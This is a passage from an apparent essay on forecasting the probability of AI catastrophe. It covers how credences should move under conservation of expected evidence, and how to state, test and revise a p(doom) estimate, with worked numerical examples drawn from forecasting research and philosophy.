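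A person who will eventually learn the truth will end with no uncertainty, so their expected total movement, measured as the sum of squared changes in credence, is p(1 − p), where p is their credence today. From 10%, that is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. A one-point step adds 0.01² = 0.0001, so a credence that moves only in one-point steps will take 900 of them on average. If the person instead learns the truth all at once, the expected total is 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9², which is also 0.09. If they never learn it for certain, they should expect a total of less than 0.09.

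If the changes were not squared, their total would have no limit, because a credence can cover any distance in enough tiny steps. Squaring makes ten one-point steps count for a tenth as much as one ten-point step.

### What forecasters' movements look like

In the 2019 working version of the paper, Augenblick and Rabin apply the rule to almost 600,000 forecasts that 3,408 volunteers made about 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. The volunteers' credences moved 20% more than the fall in their uncertainty justified. Random reporting errors probably don't explain the excess, since they would have to be about 13 percentage points for a forecast near 50%.

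Some people were consistently more prone to excess movement than others. Among people who made more forecasts than average, excess movement in the first half of a year had a correlation of 0.71 with excess movement in the second half.

The equation above shows that excess movement is positive on average only if credences tend to drift back towards 50%. A forecaster at 80% would on average be a little lower next time, and one at 10% a little higher. Overreacting to news can cause this drift, because people go too far and then have to come back. Forgetting older evidence can also cause it. If people make the same mistake about AI, a p(doom) of 10% that moves too much is probably too low, judged by its holder's later credences.

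Not all forecasts move too much. An algorithm's forecasts of baseball games moved about 7% too little. Prices on Betfair, a large betting exchange, moved about 5% too much, and only 1% too much after Augenblick and Rabin removed very small trades. Trading may therefore cancel out some of the excess in individual opinions.

### A test that doesn't need the outcome

We can't compute calibration or Brier scores until we know what happened, but we can apply the movement rule to any stretch of time. Suppose someone forecasts 200 unrelated events for the 2040s and starts at 10% on each. Over a year, each credence rises to 15% and falls back ten times. The squared changes add up to 0.05 per question, or 10 in total, but the forecaster's uncertainty hasn't fallen. We can conclude, without waiting for the 2040s, that they are overreacting to something. When Augenblick and Rabin left the final outcomes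 out of the geopolitical data, excess movement was 32%.

This is only a partial test. Someone who ignores all news will pass it, because neither their credence nor their uncertainty changes. Someone who starts with a foolish number and revises it consistently will also pass. The test can't detect errors in a move that starts at 50%, because 2p − 1 is zero there.

A single history proves very little, because an unlucky sequence of evidence can produce far more movement than expected. Someone who starts at 10% should expect total movement of 0.09. Augenblick and Rabin's best general limit for this case allows at most a 5% chance of a total above 1.64, about 18 times the expected amount. They think the true cutoff is lower, but a person's p(doom) could still swing wildly for years without failing this test.

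Too little movement is even harder to detect in one history. The person who sees a 1% risk of catastrophe each year until 2050 starts with a credence of 21.4%, so their expected total movement is 0.168. If humanity survives, they will have made 24 small downward revisions, and their total movement will be only about 0.002. Nearly all of the expected movement comes from the worlds where catastrophe strikes, so if it doesn't, even reasonable forecasts will seem to have moved too little.

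The usual remedy is more data. As a rule of thumb, Augenblick and Rabin want total movement of at least 3 before they trust their main test. Reaching that total takes about 33 resolved questions that started at 10%, and nobody has that many independent questions about AI catastrophe. Collecting p(doom) estimates from hundreds of people helps less than it seems to, because they are all reacting to the same news. It is better to test a forecaster on other long-range questions, though someone who handles those well could still overreact to news about AI.

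### How often p(doom) should change by a point

Thomas Kwa used the same arithmetic in *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently*. A credence that starts at 50% and moves in one-point steps will take an average of 2,500 steps to reach 0 or 100%. If the evidence is spread evenly over ten years, that is four or five changes a week. Kwa expects fewer in practice because some evidence comes in large pieces, but he thinks an ideal market price for AI doom would still move by at least one point in perhaps half of all weeks.

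A credence that starts at 10% takes an average of 900 steps to settle, or 1.7 a week. That average is misleading because a minority of credences climb high and move up and down for a long time before they settle. About half of all credences that start at 10% would reach 0 within some 220 steps.

In the model from the reply to Kwa's post, the only evidence is whether doom has happened, so weekly changes of a point or more are rare. Someone who starts at 50% has a 50% chance of one such week, and otherwise has none. Larger steps also use up the expected movement in far fewer changes, with 25 ten-point changes equivalent to the 2,500 one-point changes.

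Kwa's claim therefore depends on how much of the total movement comes from gradual news. The table shows this for someone at 10% who will learn the truth within ten years.

| Share of expected movement from gradual news | One-point changes in ten years, on average | How often |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 900 | 1.7 a week |
| 50% | 450 | about one every 8 days |
| 10% | 90 | about one every 6 weeks |
| 1% | 9 | about one a year |

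Kwa and the respondent later agreed that small changes would remain common if big jumps accounted for less than half of the variance. They also agreed that a sufficiently smart forecaster almost never learns nothing until the end. That seems right for someone who reads every safety evaluation and knows how to interpret it, but it is less clear for someone who follows AI through the newspapers. The evidence that matters most, such as whether a superintelligent system stays under control, may also come late for everyone.

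Studies of forecasters give some support to frequent small changes. Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020), in *Small steps to accuracy*, found that people who revised incrementally were better forecasters. In an experiment described in Scientific American, the researchers also gave an hour of training to about half of the forecasters, chosen at random. The trained group then revised in smaller, more frequent steps and was more accurate. But the training may have improved their accuracy in other ways, so the small steps could be a sign of good forecasting rather than a cause of it.

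Watching the news closely can also distort a credence. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found in an experiment and in betting and financial markets that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. Someone with this habit would move too far on each week's AI headlines and not far enough on the rare result that matters. Kwa himself advises against trying to move by one point every week.

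### Swings that come from mood

Some people's p(doom) goes up and down with their mood, or with whichever argument they heard last. Suppose someone's credence goes from 20% to 30% and back ten times. By the 1/x limit, each rise had a chance of at most 20/30, or 2/3. Each fall from 30% to 20% raises the credence in no catastrophe from 70% to 80%, so it had a chance of at most 7/8. The chance of ten round trips is therefore at most

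(2/3 × 7/8)¹⁰ ≈ 0.0046,

or about half a percent. Evidence could in principle produce such a history, but it would be a remarkable coincidence, and a person who expects to go on like this is not treating their future credences as responses to evidence.

The squared changes in those ten round trips add up to 0.2, not much more than the 0.16 that someone at 20% should expect in total. So one such history wouldn't be enough to fault this person under the movement rule, even though the 1/x limit shows that the pattern is very unlikely.

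Wider swings become suspicious much sooner. For the Samotsvety forecaster who reported oscillating between 0.2% and 20%, each upward swing is a hundredfold rise, which has a chance of at most 1%. A single round trip has a chance of at most 0.8%.

Small random errors in a stated credence can also quickly add up to as much movement as a person should expect in a lifetime. Suppose someone's stated p(doom) differs from their underlying credence by a random error of about three points, with a new error each week. Each weekly change then includes both the old error and the new one. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), which applies the movement rule to language models, notes that errors with variance σ² add 2σ² on average to each squared change. Here that is 2 × 0.03² = 0.0018 a week, or 0.09 over 50 weeks, which is all the movement that someone at 10%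 should expect before learning the truth.

A commenter under Kwa's post noticed that their p(doom) was moving by five points every one to three weeks, mostly because of further thought rather than news. They calculated that, starting from 50%, they should expect about 100 moves of that size in ten years, or slightly less than one a month, so they were moving roughly two or three times too often. Thinking can justify a revision, since nobody has worked out everything that follows from what they already know. But someone who keeps returning to the same two or three arguments and finds a different one persuasive each time would do better to settle on a credence that takes all of them into account.

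### Resilience

A credence is resilient if its holder expects it to move little as more evidence arrives. EA Forum's *Credal resilience* gives essentially this definition. The idea is related to what the economist John Maynard Keynes called the weight of evidence, meaning how much relevant evidence a probability rests on. The philosopher Brian Skyrms wrote about resilience in a 1977 paper.

Gregory Lewis's *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty* (2020) suggests stating a credence along with how much it is expected to change with more work. Lewis might have a credence of 50% both that a coin will land heads and that it is before noon in a place he has never heard of. A few seconds on the internet would take the second credence close to 0 or 1, but no amount of searching would tell him how the coin will land. A forecaster might put the chance of a famine in South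 Sudan at 12% and add that five more hours of work would probably move the estimate by six points. Unlike a range, this gives people a single probability to use in a decision.

Under the movement rule, anyone at 50% who will eventually learn the truth should expect total movement of 0.25, however resilient their credence is. A credence is more resilient when less of that movement comes before the outcome. For a well-tested coin, almost all of it comes when the coin lands.

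Suppose someone has a 50% credence in AI catastrophe and expects five years of research to move it to either 20% or 80%, with equal probability. The research accounts for 0.3² = 0.09 of the expected movement, and learning the outcome accounts for the other 0.16. Their 50% is much less resilient than the coin's, so they have far more reason to pay for research before making a decision they can't reverse.

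How resilient a credence is also depends on which evidence a person has in mind. A commenter who summarised Skyrms's paper under Lewis's post lists several possibilities, including what the person will actually learn, what they could learn by thinking hard, and what a superforecaster would say in their place. For a credence about AI, the choice can make a large difference. If Irving is right that the basic debates will stay open until it is too late, his credence of about 50% may hardly move before the outcome, even though the evidence behind it is thin. It would be stable because the evidence that could change it won't arrive in time, unlike the coin's 50%, which is stable because people already know nearly everything that would help them predict the toss.

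## When a predictable revision can be reasonable

The limits on how a credence should move apply to someone who learns by Bayes' rule, forgets nothing, and already grasps every possibility and every logical consequence of their beliefs. Nobody meets these conditions, because people forget evidence, pick up opinions from their friends, and think of dangers they had not considered before. They can therefore expect their credence to rise or fall on average, and whether they should adjust it now depends on why they expect the change.

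### Deferring to your future self

In 1984 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen argued that people should treat their future selves as experts. His principle, known as Reflection, is

P_now(H | P_later(H) = r) = r.

Under van Fraassen's Reflection principle, if you learned only that your credence in AI catastrophe will be 30% next year, your credence should be 30% today. If you don't know what your future credence will be, your credence today should be the average of the ones you might hold, so conservation of expected evidence follows. But the principle makes no exception for people who expect to forget things or reason badly.

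He defended it with a Dutch book in which the bets are made at different times. Suppose the person in the GPT-6 example knows that a scary GPT-6 would frighten them into a credence of 50%, but thinks today that it would justify only 20%. They put the chance of a scary GPT-6 at 80%. If we ignore the problem of collecting the money, a bookmaker can make three bets with them, each at a price they consider fair at the time.

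| What the bookmaker does | If GPT-6 is scary | If it isn't |
|---|---|---|
| Buys a ticket that pays $100 in a catastrophe, for $20, with a refund if GPT-6 isn't scary | −$20 | $0 |
| Bets against a scary GPT-6 | −$6 | +$24 |
| Sells the ticket back to the frightened person | +$50 | no sale |
| Total | +$24 | +$24 |

The bookmaker makes $24 either way, without knowing anything about AI that the person doesn't.

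Even so, *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* reports that most philosophers find Reflection implausible. *Distorted Reflection* (Briggs 2009) collects the main counterexamples. Christensen imagines a drug that makes people 99% sure they can fly by flapping their arms. Someone about to take it shouldn't become 99% sure now. William Talbott imagines a person eating spaghetti who knows they will eventually forget the meal and remember only that they have spaghetti one night in ten. Their later credence that they had spaghetti tonight will be 10%, but while eating it they should be nearly certain.

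Christensen concludes that bets made at different times reveal nothing wrong, because a person who changes their mind is no more inconsistent than two people who disagree. Briggs thinks this goes too far, since people need some consistency over time to make plans. Briggs distinguishes incoherence from self-doubt. Someone who expects a drug to distort their judgement may be right, and the bookmaker profits only because of the bad bet that person will make after taking the drug. *Diachronic Dutch Books* notes that many of the counterexamples need adjusting to work against van Fraassen's exact principle, but the basic objection is hard to resist.

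Briggs also gives a version of the principle that allows for expected mistakes:

P_now(H | P_later(H) = r) = r − D,

where D is the amount by which you expect r to exceed what your evidence will then support. Suppose a very persuasive magician is going to tell you how a fair coin landed, and you know you will believe him completely. You are 90% sure that he knows the answer, and otherwise he is guessing. If he says heads, you will be 100% sure of heads, but today you should put the probability of heads in that case at 95%, because he will be right whenever he knows and half the time when he guesses. D is 5 points here. With the flying drug, D is nearly the whole 99%.

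When D is zero, someone who expects to revise a credence should revise it now. In an example from Luc Bovens, a scientist at a small university seems to have strong evidence for a groundbreaking hypothesis, but knows that most scientists in this position come to doubt their discoveries within three months, and for good reasons. Briggs concludes that this scientist should already doubt the hypothesis.

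### Carlsmith's 5% and the fear of flying

Joe Carlsmith discovered a predictable revision in his own estimate. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, estimated the probability that AI systems seeking power would permanently disempower nearly all of humanity by 2070, and that this would be an existential catastrophe. He multiplied six probabilities, each conditional on the steps before it:

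| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can build, at a reasonable cost, AI systems that plan strategically and outperform the best humans at powerful tasks such as research or persuasion | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| It is much harder to build systems that won't seek power than attractive ones that will | 40% |
| Some systems in use seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
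| This grows into the permanent disempowerment of nearly everyone | 40% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is 5.1%. The whole argument depends on the first step, so he was committed to a credence of about 8% (5.1/65) if people built the systems.

Soon after publishing, he realised that if he were faced with machines that surpassed humans at science, strategy and persuasion, he wouldn't expect to feel 92% sure that things would turn out fine. In May 2022 he added a note saying that his estimate was now above 10%. If he still gave the first step 65%, his estimate was above 15% on the assumption that people build the systems. He has since said that new evidence may explain some of the increase, but that he may simply have been wrong in 2021.

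Carlsmith was right to treat the mismatch as a problem, but expecting to feel more afraid later isn't always a reason to raise an estimate now. He gives the example of someone with a flying phobia, who knows they will think a crash much more likely once they are on the plane. They shouldn't raise their estimate before boarding, because they will learn almost nothing about the plane's safety by getting on it, and they are just as frightened on flights that land safely.

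Someone who works with a powerful AI system for a month could learn, for example, how often it ignores instructions and whether its developers can explain why. Carlsmith trusts his future self mainly because he will have more data. He also thinks some ideas are hard to grasp from a distance, and compares a journalist who has the correct number of war casualties with a soldier who knows what a casualty is. This second reason is weaker, because the soldier knows better how bad a casualty is but not necessarily how many there will be. A more vivid sense of the danger can improve a probability estimate only if the estimate was too low because the person had failed to imagine what such a system could do.

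Briggs's correction allows for partial trust in a future credence. The person in the GPT-6 example has a credence of 18% today if they ignore their future fear, and 42% if they accept all of it. Suppose they decide that a scary GPT-6 would justify 35%, and the other 15 points of their future 50% would be panic. Their credence today should then be 0.8 × 35 + 0.2 × 10 = 30%.

If Carlsmith later becomes less worried, that change needs the same scrutiny. He says that meeting a very advanced AI and feeling less worried than he expected would be evidence too. But he also notes that people quickly get used to new technology, and that an AI which once sounded alarming can seem harmless when it arrives in an ordinary week. His friends and colleagues are another possible source of bias because, as he says in the 2021 report, they are heavily selected for being concerned about AI. If spending time with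 them will make him more worried whether or not the danger is real, he should count that part of the expected rise in D.

There is a simple way to check how much of a new fear the latest evidence can explain. Bayes' rule implies that

P(H | E) ≤ P(H) / P(E),

because P(E | H) can't be more than 1. If someone was 95% sure that this year's AI systems would be as capable as they turned out to be, seeing those capabilities can raise a credence of 10% to at most 10.5%. A jump to 30% has to come from something else they learned, from a mistake in the old estimate, or from an overreaction.

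Carlsmith noticed this kind of overreaction in himself when researchers put 25 AI characters in a simulated town and the characters organised a Valentine's Day party. He felt more inclined to believe that we all live in a simulation, although he had already been nearly certain that he would see an experiment like this.

### Thinking longer

A credence can also change without new evidence. Carlsmith imagines someone pressed for the probability that the next president will be a potato. They say 1 in 10⁵⁰, then change it to 1 in 10⁴⁰. The questioner replies that the person's credence has just risen by a factor of ten billion, which the person should have thought almost impossible a second earlier.

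The questioner is correct under the 1/x limit. Carlsmith answers that the limit doesn't fit a person who never worked out what they expected to say later, and who simply made one rough guess at a very small number and then another. Nobody should keep a bad estimate just to look consistent, so a person who said 0.1% last year and now thinks 10% is right should say 10% rather than compromise on 1%.

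Bayes' rule doesn't cover such corrections because it assumes that people have already drawn every conclusion that follows from what they know. Somebody who hasn't multiplied 17 by 23 might reasonably be 50% sure that the answer is above 400. When they work it out, they get 391 and their credence drops to 0, although they have learned nothing new about the world.

Conservation of expected evidence is still useful here as a rule of thumb. If someone thinks another week of careful thought would raise their p(doom) from 5% to 8% on average, they should probably say 8% already. But they need a reason to think the extra week would improve their judgement. A week spent reading only frightening scenarios might also raise their number to 8%, and they shouldn't change their estimate now because of that.

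### Possibilities that nobody had considered

People can't apply Bayes' rule to a hypothesis they haven't thought of, because they have no credence in it to revise. Carlsmith writes that visions of the future like his are usually wrong, often in ways that nobody discussing them considered. He also treats his 5% as a lower bound on the probability of the kind of catastrophe he describes, because AI systems might seek and gain power in ways that don't fit his six steps. He says he would add perhaps a percentage point or two for this.

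People who reserve some probability for dangers they haven't imagined need to revise their credence less when they learn of one. Suppose someone gives 80% to futures they can describe and 20% to futures they can't. They put the chance of catastrophe at 10% in the first group and guess 20% for the second. Their credence in catastrophe is 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 12%, including 4 percentage points for dangers they haven't imagined. A colleague then describes a new route to catastrophe that seems 3% likely. If this is the sort of danger they were allowing for, the 3 points come out of those 4, and their total stays at 12%.

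The estimate should rise only if the discovery suggests that the 4 points set aside for undiscovered dangers were too few, for example because new dangers keep turning up faster than expected. A person whose p(doom) rises with every new scenario they read has probably set nothing aside. They should make a single upward correction now and expect later scenarios to move them much less. Someone whose estimate falls with every new safety proposal should likewise make a single downward correction and expect later proposals to move them much less.

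### Dorst's argument from ambiguous evidence

So far, every reasonable exception has involved a person who falls short of some ideal. Dorst argues in *Rational Polarization* (2023) that even perfectly rational people can expect their opinions to move in a particular direction. One of his examples is the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who in 1961 was choosing between Oxford and Harvard. Cohen had no view on whether philosophers can separate statements that are true by definition from statements that are true because of the facts. Most students at Oxford accepted this distinction and most at Harvard rejected it, so he could predict his later view from his choice of university. A graduate choosing between an AI safety institute and a chip company may be able to make a similar prediction about their p(doom).

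Dorst thinks such opinions, which most people would call irrational, can be rational when the evidence is ambiguous, meaning that a rational person can't be sure how they ought to respond to it. In his example, Haley has seven seconds to decide whether a string such as P?A?ET can be completed to make an English word. A fair coin has determined whether her string has a solution, and when there is one she finds it half the time. If she sees "planet", she knows the string has a solution, but if she sees nothing, she should wonder whether she has missed something obvious.

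| What happens | Chance | Credence in a word, standard account | Credence in a word, Dorst's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| She finds a word | 25% | 100% | 100% |
| There is a word but she misses it | 25% | 33% | 67% |
| There is no word | 50% | 33% | 33% |
| Average | | 50% | 58% |

On the standard account, Haley learns only whether she found a word, so every failure lowers her credence in a solution to 33%. Dorst adds that strings with a solution contain subtle hints. He thinks she should respond to the hints even though she can't be certain that she has noticed any. The credences he recommends are at least as close to the truth as the standard ones in every row, and closer in one, so she has good reason to prefer them. But they average 58%, while she started at 50%. After hundreds of puzzles, she would be confident that well over half had solutions, despite knowing that the coin was fair.

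*Contra Kevin Dorst's Rational Polarization* replies that the effect disappears once we specify what Haley observes. Suppose that when she fails to find a word, she has an 80% chance of feeling that there is one if she missed it, and a 20% chance if there was nothing to find. By Bayes' rule, the feeling raises her credence that there is a word to 67%. Its absence lowers her credence to 11%, and her average credence is 50% again. A commenter under the post asks why, before the search, Haley would refuse to sell for 49 cents a ticket that pays $1 if there is no word, if she expects it to be worth less to her afterwards. On Dorst's figures, it would then be worth about 42 cents on average.

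Haley could also improve on Dorst's credences if she knew about her habit. If she lowered the 67% and the 33% by 11 points each, her average credence would return to 50%, and her expected Brier score would improve from 0.083 to 0.074. Dorst assumes in a footnote that she has no such alternative.

*Updating for Externalists* discusses a more serious problem for people who can be unsure what they have learned. If they follow the usual rule for revising credences, they can design experiments guaranteed to make them more confident of anything they like. Dorst tries to avoid this by allowing only changes that people expect to make their credences more accurate.

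Dorst's account is more convincing as an explanation of how careful people's views drift apart than as a defence of the drift. Someone who already thinks AI is dangerous will probably look harder for mistakes in reassuring papers than in alarming ones. As Dorst explains in *How do reasonable people disagree* (MIT News), finding a mistake gives them clear evidence, whereas finding none leaves them unsure what to think. Each search may well make them better informed about that paper. But once they notice that they mainly check reassuring papers, they can expect the drift, and should either allow for it or check alarming papers just as hard.

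### Learning slowly about a changing world

People who reason without mistakes but don't know how the world works can also make a long run of revisions in one direction. Professional forecasters of interest rates tend to repeat their errors, and economists can partly predict those errors from the forecasters' latest revisions. Many economists have taken this as proof that the forecasters are irrational.

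*Learning About the Long Run* (Farmer, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2021) reproduced the errors with simulated forecasters who follow Bayes' rule exactly but have to learn from the data how interest rates behave. In 1951 these forecasters thought large, lasting changes in rates unlikely, which was reasonable after a long history of gold and silver money. Rates then rose and fell much further than that history suggested, and the forecasters took decades to adjust. In a separate simulation, forecasters were still far from the truth after 70 years. Those who at first expected changes to fade sooner than they did underreacted to news, and those who expected changes to last longer than they did overreacted.

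None of this breaks the principle, which limits only what people can expect of their own credences. The simulated forecasters didn't expect to be wrong in a particular direction. Their errors were predictable only to someone who knew more than they did about how interest rates behave.

The same thing could happen with AI. Suppose someone gives a 20% probability to AI being on a fast trend and 80% to a slow one. Each year has an 80% chance of big advances if the trend is fast and a 40% chance if it is slow. The table shows how the person's probabilities for the two trends change over four years of big advances.

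| Years of big advances so far | Credence in the fast trend | Chance that it rises next year | Credence after a rise | Credence after a fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 48% | 33% | 8% |
| 1 | 33% | 53% | 50% | 14% |
| 2 | 50% | 60% | 67% | 25% |
| 3 | 67% | 67% | 80% | 40% |
| 4 | 80% | 72% | 89% | 57% |

Their credence quadruples over four years, and the steps look predictable afterwards. But at the start, the chance of four rises in a row was only 10%, and every row of the table satisfies conservation of expected evidence.

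### "Just update all the way"

Someone with a history like this may hear that they should have noticed the trend and jumped to its end. *Rational predictions often update predictably* (Lewis, 2023) quotes a post in which Yudkowsky complains about people who "slowly update in excruciatingly predictable directions". For the person in the table, as for the one waiting for a solution to alignment, jumping to 100% would ignore the chance of a fall, which at 67% is one in three.

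Lewis also explains why the next rise becomes more likely as a credence climbs. Someone who thinks a candidate has a 60% chance of winning an election should usually expect the next news to favour that candidate. In his example, good news raises their credence to 63% and bad news lowers it to 54%, so good news must have a two-thirds chance. If the candidate is going to win, the forecast will probably rise gradually until election day, even though the forecaster revises correctly at every step.

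People who do jump early can look wiser than they are. Lewis imagines ten questions on which a well-calibrated consensus gives 90% and a bolder forecaster gives 99%. Nine of the events happen. On those nine, the consensus gradually moves to the bolder forecaster's view, so that forecaster seems to have been ahead of everyone. But the one event that doesn't happen gives the bolder forecaster a worse average Brier score, 0.098 against 0.090 for the consensus (lower is better). Someone who says they saw AI risk coming years before others may have had better judgement, or may just have been overconfident on a question where the consensus later moved towards their view.

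A steady rise in a person's credence can also mean that it is already too high. A commenter under *Somewhat against “just update all the way”* describes hearing one person after another announce that they now believe something. If the speakers judged the evidence separately, each announcement justifies a small revision. But if the same few findings persuaded them all, the listener has counted those findings many times and should lower their credence. This could easily happen with p(doom), since AI researchers read the same papers and one another's posts.

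The right response to a series of rises in a credence therefore depends on what caused them. A person can write down the evidence behind each rise and ask whether it was new at the time. If it was, they should keep their current credence. If the later rises came from the same evidence as the earlier ones, they should reverse part of the increase. They should raise their credence further only if they find that their earlier revisions were too small, for example because they moved two percentage points each time to avoid the embarrassment of a larger revision.

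A single history of revisions usually isn't enough to settle this. Lewis suggests checking many questions to see whether forecasts become more underconfident with each revision, which would be a sign of sluggishness. He suspects that weak forecasters more often make the opposite mistake of overreacting to recent news.

### After repeatedly underestimating AI progress

Forecasters who have underestimated AI progress several times in a row have better grounds for adjusting their forecasts in advance. If someone writes down a 30% chance that AI will reach some level by 2032 but privately expects progress to beat their forecast again, 30% isn't their real credence. They have a reason to expect the error, so conservation of expected evidence requires them to account for it in their current forecast.

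They should correct the estimate that contained the error. Suppose this forecaster gives a 30% chance that AI reaches that level by 2032, and puts the probability of AI catastrophe by 2050 at 12% if it does and 2% if it doesn't. Their overall credence is then 5%. If their record persuades them to raise the 30% to 50%, their credence in catastrophe becomes 0.5 × 12% + 0.5 × 2% = 7%. The 12% may need to rise as well if their misses came from a general belief that AI systems would remain simple tools, because that belief probably lowered it too.

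The correction should be smaller if the forecaster may already have fixed the error, as Todd says he had by the end of 2025. If there is a 60% chance that their latest forecast still has the old bias and a 40% chance that it doesn't, their credence in catastrophe should be 0.6 × 7 + 0.4 × 5 = 6.2%.

Economic forecasts show the danger of correcting for a bias that has ended. The US Congressional Budget Office greatly underestimated growth in the 1990s and greatly overestimated it after the 2008 financial crisis. Permanently raising the Office's forecasts to correct for the 1990s would have made the later errors worse. Farmer and colleagues also cite research in which adding past revisions to a forecasting model made its new predictions less accurate, even though those revisions had seemed to explain past errors.

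AI forecasters get feedback much faster than people who forecast interest rates decades ahead. They can publish both ordinary and corrected forecasts of benchmark scores and company revenue for the next six months, then see which are more accurate. They should keep or increase the correction if the ordinary forecasts are still too low, and drop it if the corrected ones are too high, even if everyone around them is still revising upwards.

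## How to state and revise a probability of AI catastrophe

People can check and correct a credence only if they stated it clearly. A bare "6%" leaves them almost nothing to compare with later events. The example below is about a definite event, AI killing at least 10% of humanity by the end of 2050. All its numbers are invented.

### A worked example

Suppose someone isn't sure how fast AI will progress up to 2030. They borrow the slow and rapid scenarios from the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP survey and count anything in between as a middle scenario.

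| Progress up to 2030 | Chance | Risk of catastrophe by 2050 | Contribution to the total | Change on learning the pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 30% | 1% | 0.3 points | −5.4 points |
| Middling | 40% | 4% | 1.6 points | −2.4 points |
| Rapid | 30% | 15% | 4.5 points | +8.6 points |

The contributions add up to a credence of 6.4%. If this person learns only the pace, their credence has a 70% chance of falling and a 30% chance of rising. Weighted by probability, the falls and the rise each come to 2.58 percentage points, so the expected change is zero.

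This person agrees with the median LEAP expert about the slow world but puts the probability of catastrophe in the rapid world at 15%, three times the expert's 5%. Nobody could tell this from the 6.4% alone.

Suppose progress turns out to be rapid and the person says 40%, although they had earlier estimated 15% for that case. Going from 15% to 40% takes further evidence that is about 3.8 times as probable if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. They may have such evidence. Perhaps the 15% was a weighted average, based on a 20% chance that AI systems would keep escaping their developers' control if progress was rapid. They put the risk of catastrophe at 40% if that happened and at 8.75% if it didn't. If the escapes happened, 40% is consistent with their earlier estimates.

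If they have seen only the rapid progress, either the 40% is too high and they are overreacting now, or the old 15% was too low. In the second case, their original credence should have been 0.3 + 1.6 + 12 = 13.9%, more than twice what they said.

### What to include in the statement

A useful version of this person's view fits into a short paragraph:

> I think there is about a 6% chance that AI will kill at least 10% of humanity by the end of 2050. This estimate allows for the laws and safety measures I expect, not just today's. It would be 1% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow, 4% if it is middling and 15% if it is rapid. I will probably lower my estimate by 2030, but I expect the average size of the change, up or down, to be about five points. If progress is rapid, my estimate will be 40% if AI systems also keep escaping their developers' control, and about 9% if they don't.

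The first sentence names the event and the date, which prevents the ambiguity that *Stop talking about p(doom)* complains about.

The second sentence states the assumptions behind the number. At a public event at Harvard, audience members estimated the probability of existential risk from advanced AI "developed unimpeded". Their median estimate rose from 50% to 70% over the event, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Neither figure is comparable with the 6%, which allows for people impeding AI development. "Unimpeded" could also mean several things, such as no new laws or no safety testing at all. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, which presents the survey by Saeri and colleagues, is more precise. It defines "business as usual" as adding no safeguards specific to AI.

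The five points describe how resilient the credence is. This is worth stating because, in the Harvard survey, the people who knew least about the subject beforehand changed their estimates the most. Someone who says 50% but would say 70% after one evening has a much less resilient credence than someone who has said 50% for years, even if a survey records the same answer for both.

The rest of the paragraph lists observations that would change the number and gives the size of each change. This partly answers an objection in Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong*, that no outcome could show a p(doom) of 30% to be mistaken. The essay recommends that researchers make claims that can fail, for example that AI models beyond a certain level of capability will resist correction. The person in the example has made such claims about the pace of progress and about escapes. Nobody can check the 15% in the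 same way, because no tested theory connects rapid progress to mass death. But anyone who uses the findings about AI systems to decide how much to spend on preventing a catastrophe has to make some judgement about that connection, and it is better to state that judgement.

### What the decimals convey

The person's arithmetic gives 6.4%, but they say "about 6%" because the inputs are guesses. If they moved five percentage points from slow progress to rapid progress, the total would be 7.1%. They should still keep the 6.4% in their notes, since rounding at every step can produce a noticeable error.

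Rounding too much also loses information. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2017), Friedman, Baker and colleagues rounded each of 888,328 forecasts of world events to the midpoint of a wider interval and measured how much their Brier scores worsened.

| Steps between 0 and 100% | Average worsening, all forecasters | Average worsening, superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Seven | 2% | 40% |
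| Three | 12% | 236% |
| Two | 31% | 562% |

The superforecasters' losses look very large partly because their scores were already so good that a small extra error worsened them by a large percentage. On the median question, their scores worsened by 10%, 55% and 142%.

Most survey medians for AI catastrophe fall in the lowest of the seven steps, between 0 and 14%. Rounding forecasts in that step to about 7% made the superforecasters' scores 86% worse on average. For all forecasters together, the same rounding slightly improved the score on the median question. So some people can distinguish 1% from 6%, but many can't reliably.

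The average superforecaster in the study could reliably use about 11 steps on the probability scale, each about nine percentage points wide. However, forecasters made these predictions an average of 76 days before the questions closed, so the study doesn't show that anyone can distinguish 6% from 7% for an event in 2050. Whole percentages are too coarse for very small probabilities, because 0.6% and 1.4% both round to 1% even though the second is more than twice the first.

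### One's own reading and the final credence

Robins (2026), in *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, gives two figures. The first, 42.22%, is his "inside view". He gets it by assigning probabilities to a list of reasons why AI might not doom humanity, such as that researchers will solve alignment or that intelligence brings moral goodness. He then gives 60% of the weight to the median superforecaster in the LEAP survey, who put the chance of a catastrophe by 2050 at 0.88%:

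0.6 × 0.88% + 0.4 × 42.22% = 17.42%.

His credence is 17.42%. It would be 42.22% if he ignored that people with good forecasting records disagree with him, but betting at those odds would be a mistake by his own standards.

It is still useful to publish both your own reading of the arguments and your final credence, which also takes other people's views into account. Suppose three researchers would say 2%, 20% and 20% from their own readings. The first publishes 2%. The second averages that with their own 20% and publishes 11%. The third averages 2%, 11% and 20%, and also publishes 11%. A journalist who averages the published figures gets 8%, whereas the average of the three independent readings is 14%, because the first researcher's opinion is included in all three published figures. Surveyors who want to combine people's judgements should therefore ask for their own readings, while a minister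 who asks one adviser for a number to act on should get the adviser's final credence.

The two decimals in 17.42% let readers check the sum, but the estimate isn't that precise. Robins calls the 60% weight "largely arbitrary". A weight of 50% would have given 21.6%, and 70% would have given 13.3%. He also mentions that he could have averaged on a logarithmic scale. Averaging log-odds with the same weights would have given about 5%. The two inputs also describe different outcomes, because the superforecasters' 0.88% covers any AI catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, which is easier to satisfy than extinction. A more accurate summary would be "Somewhere around 5% to 20%, depending on how far I trust superforecasters".

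### How people understand words, numbers and ranges

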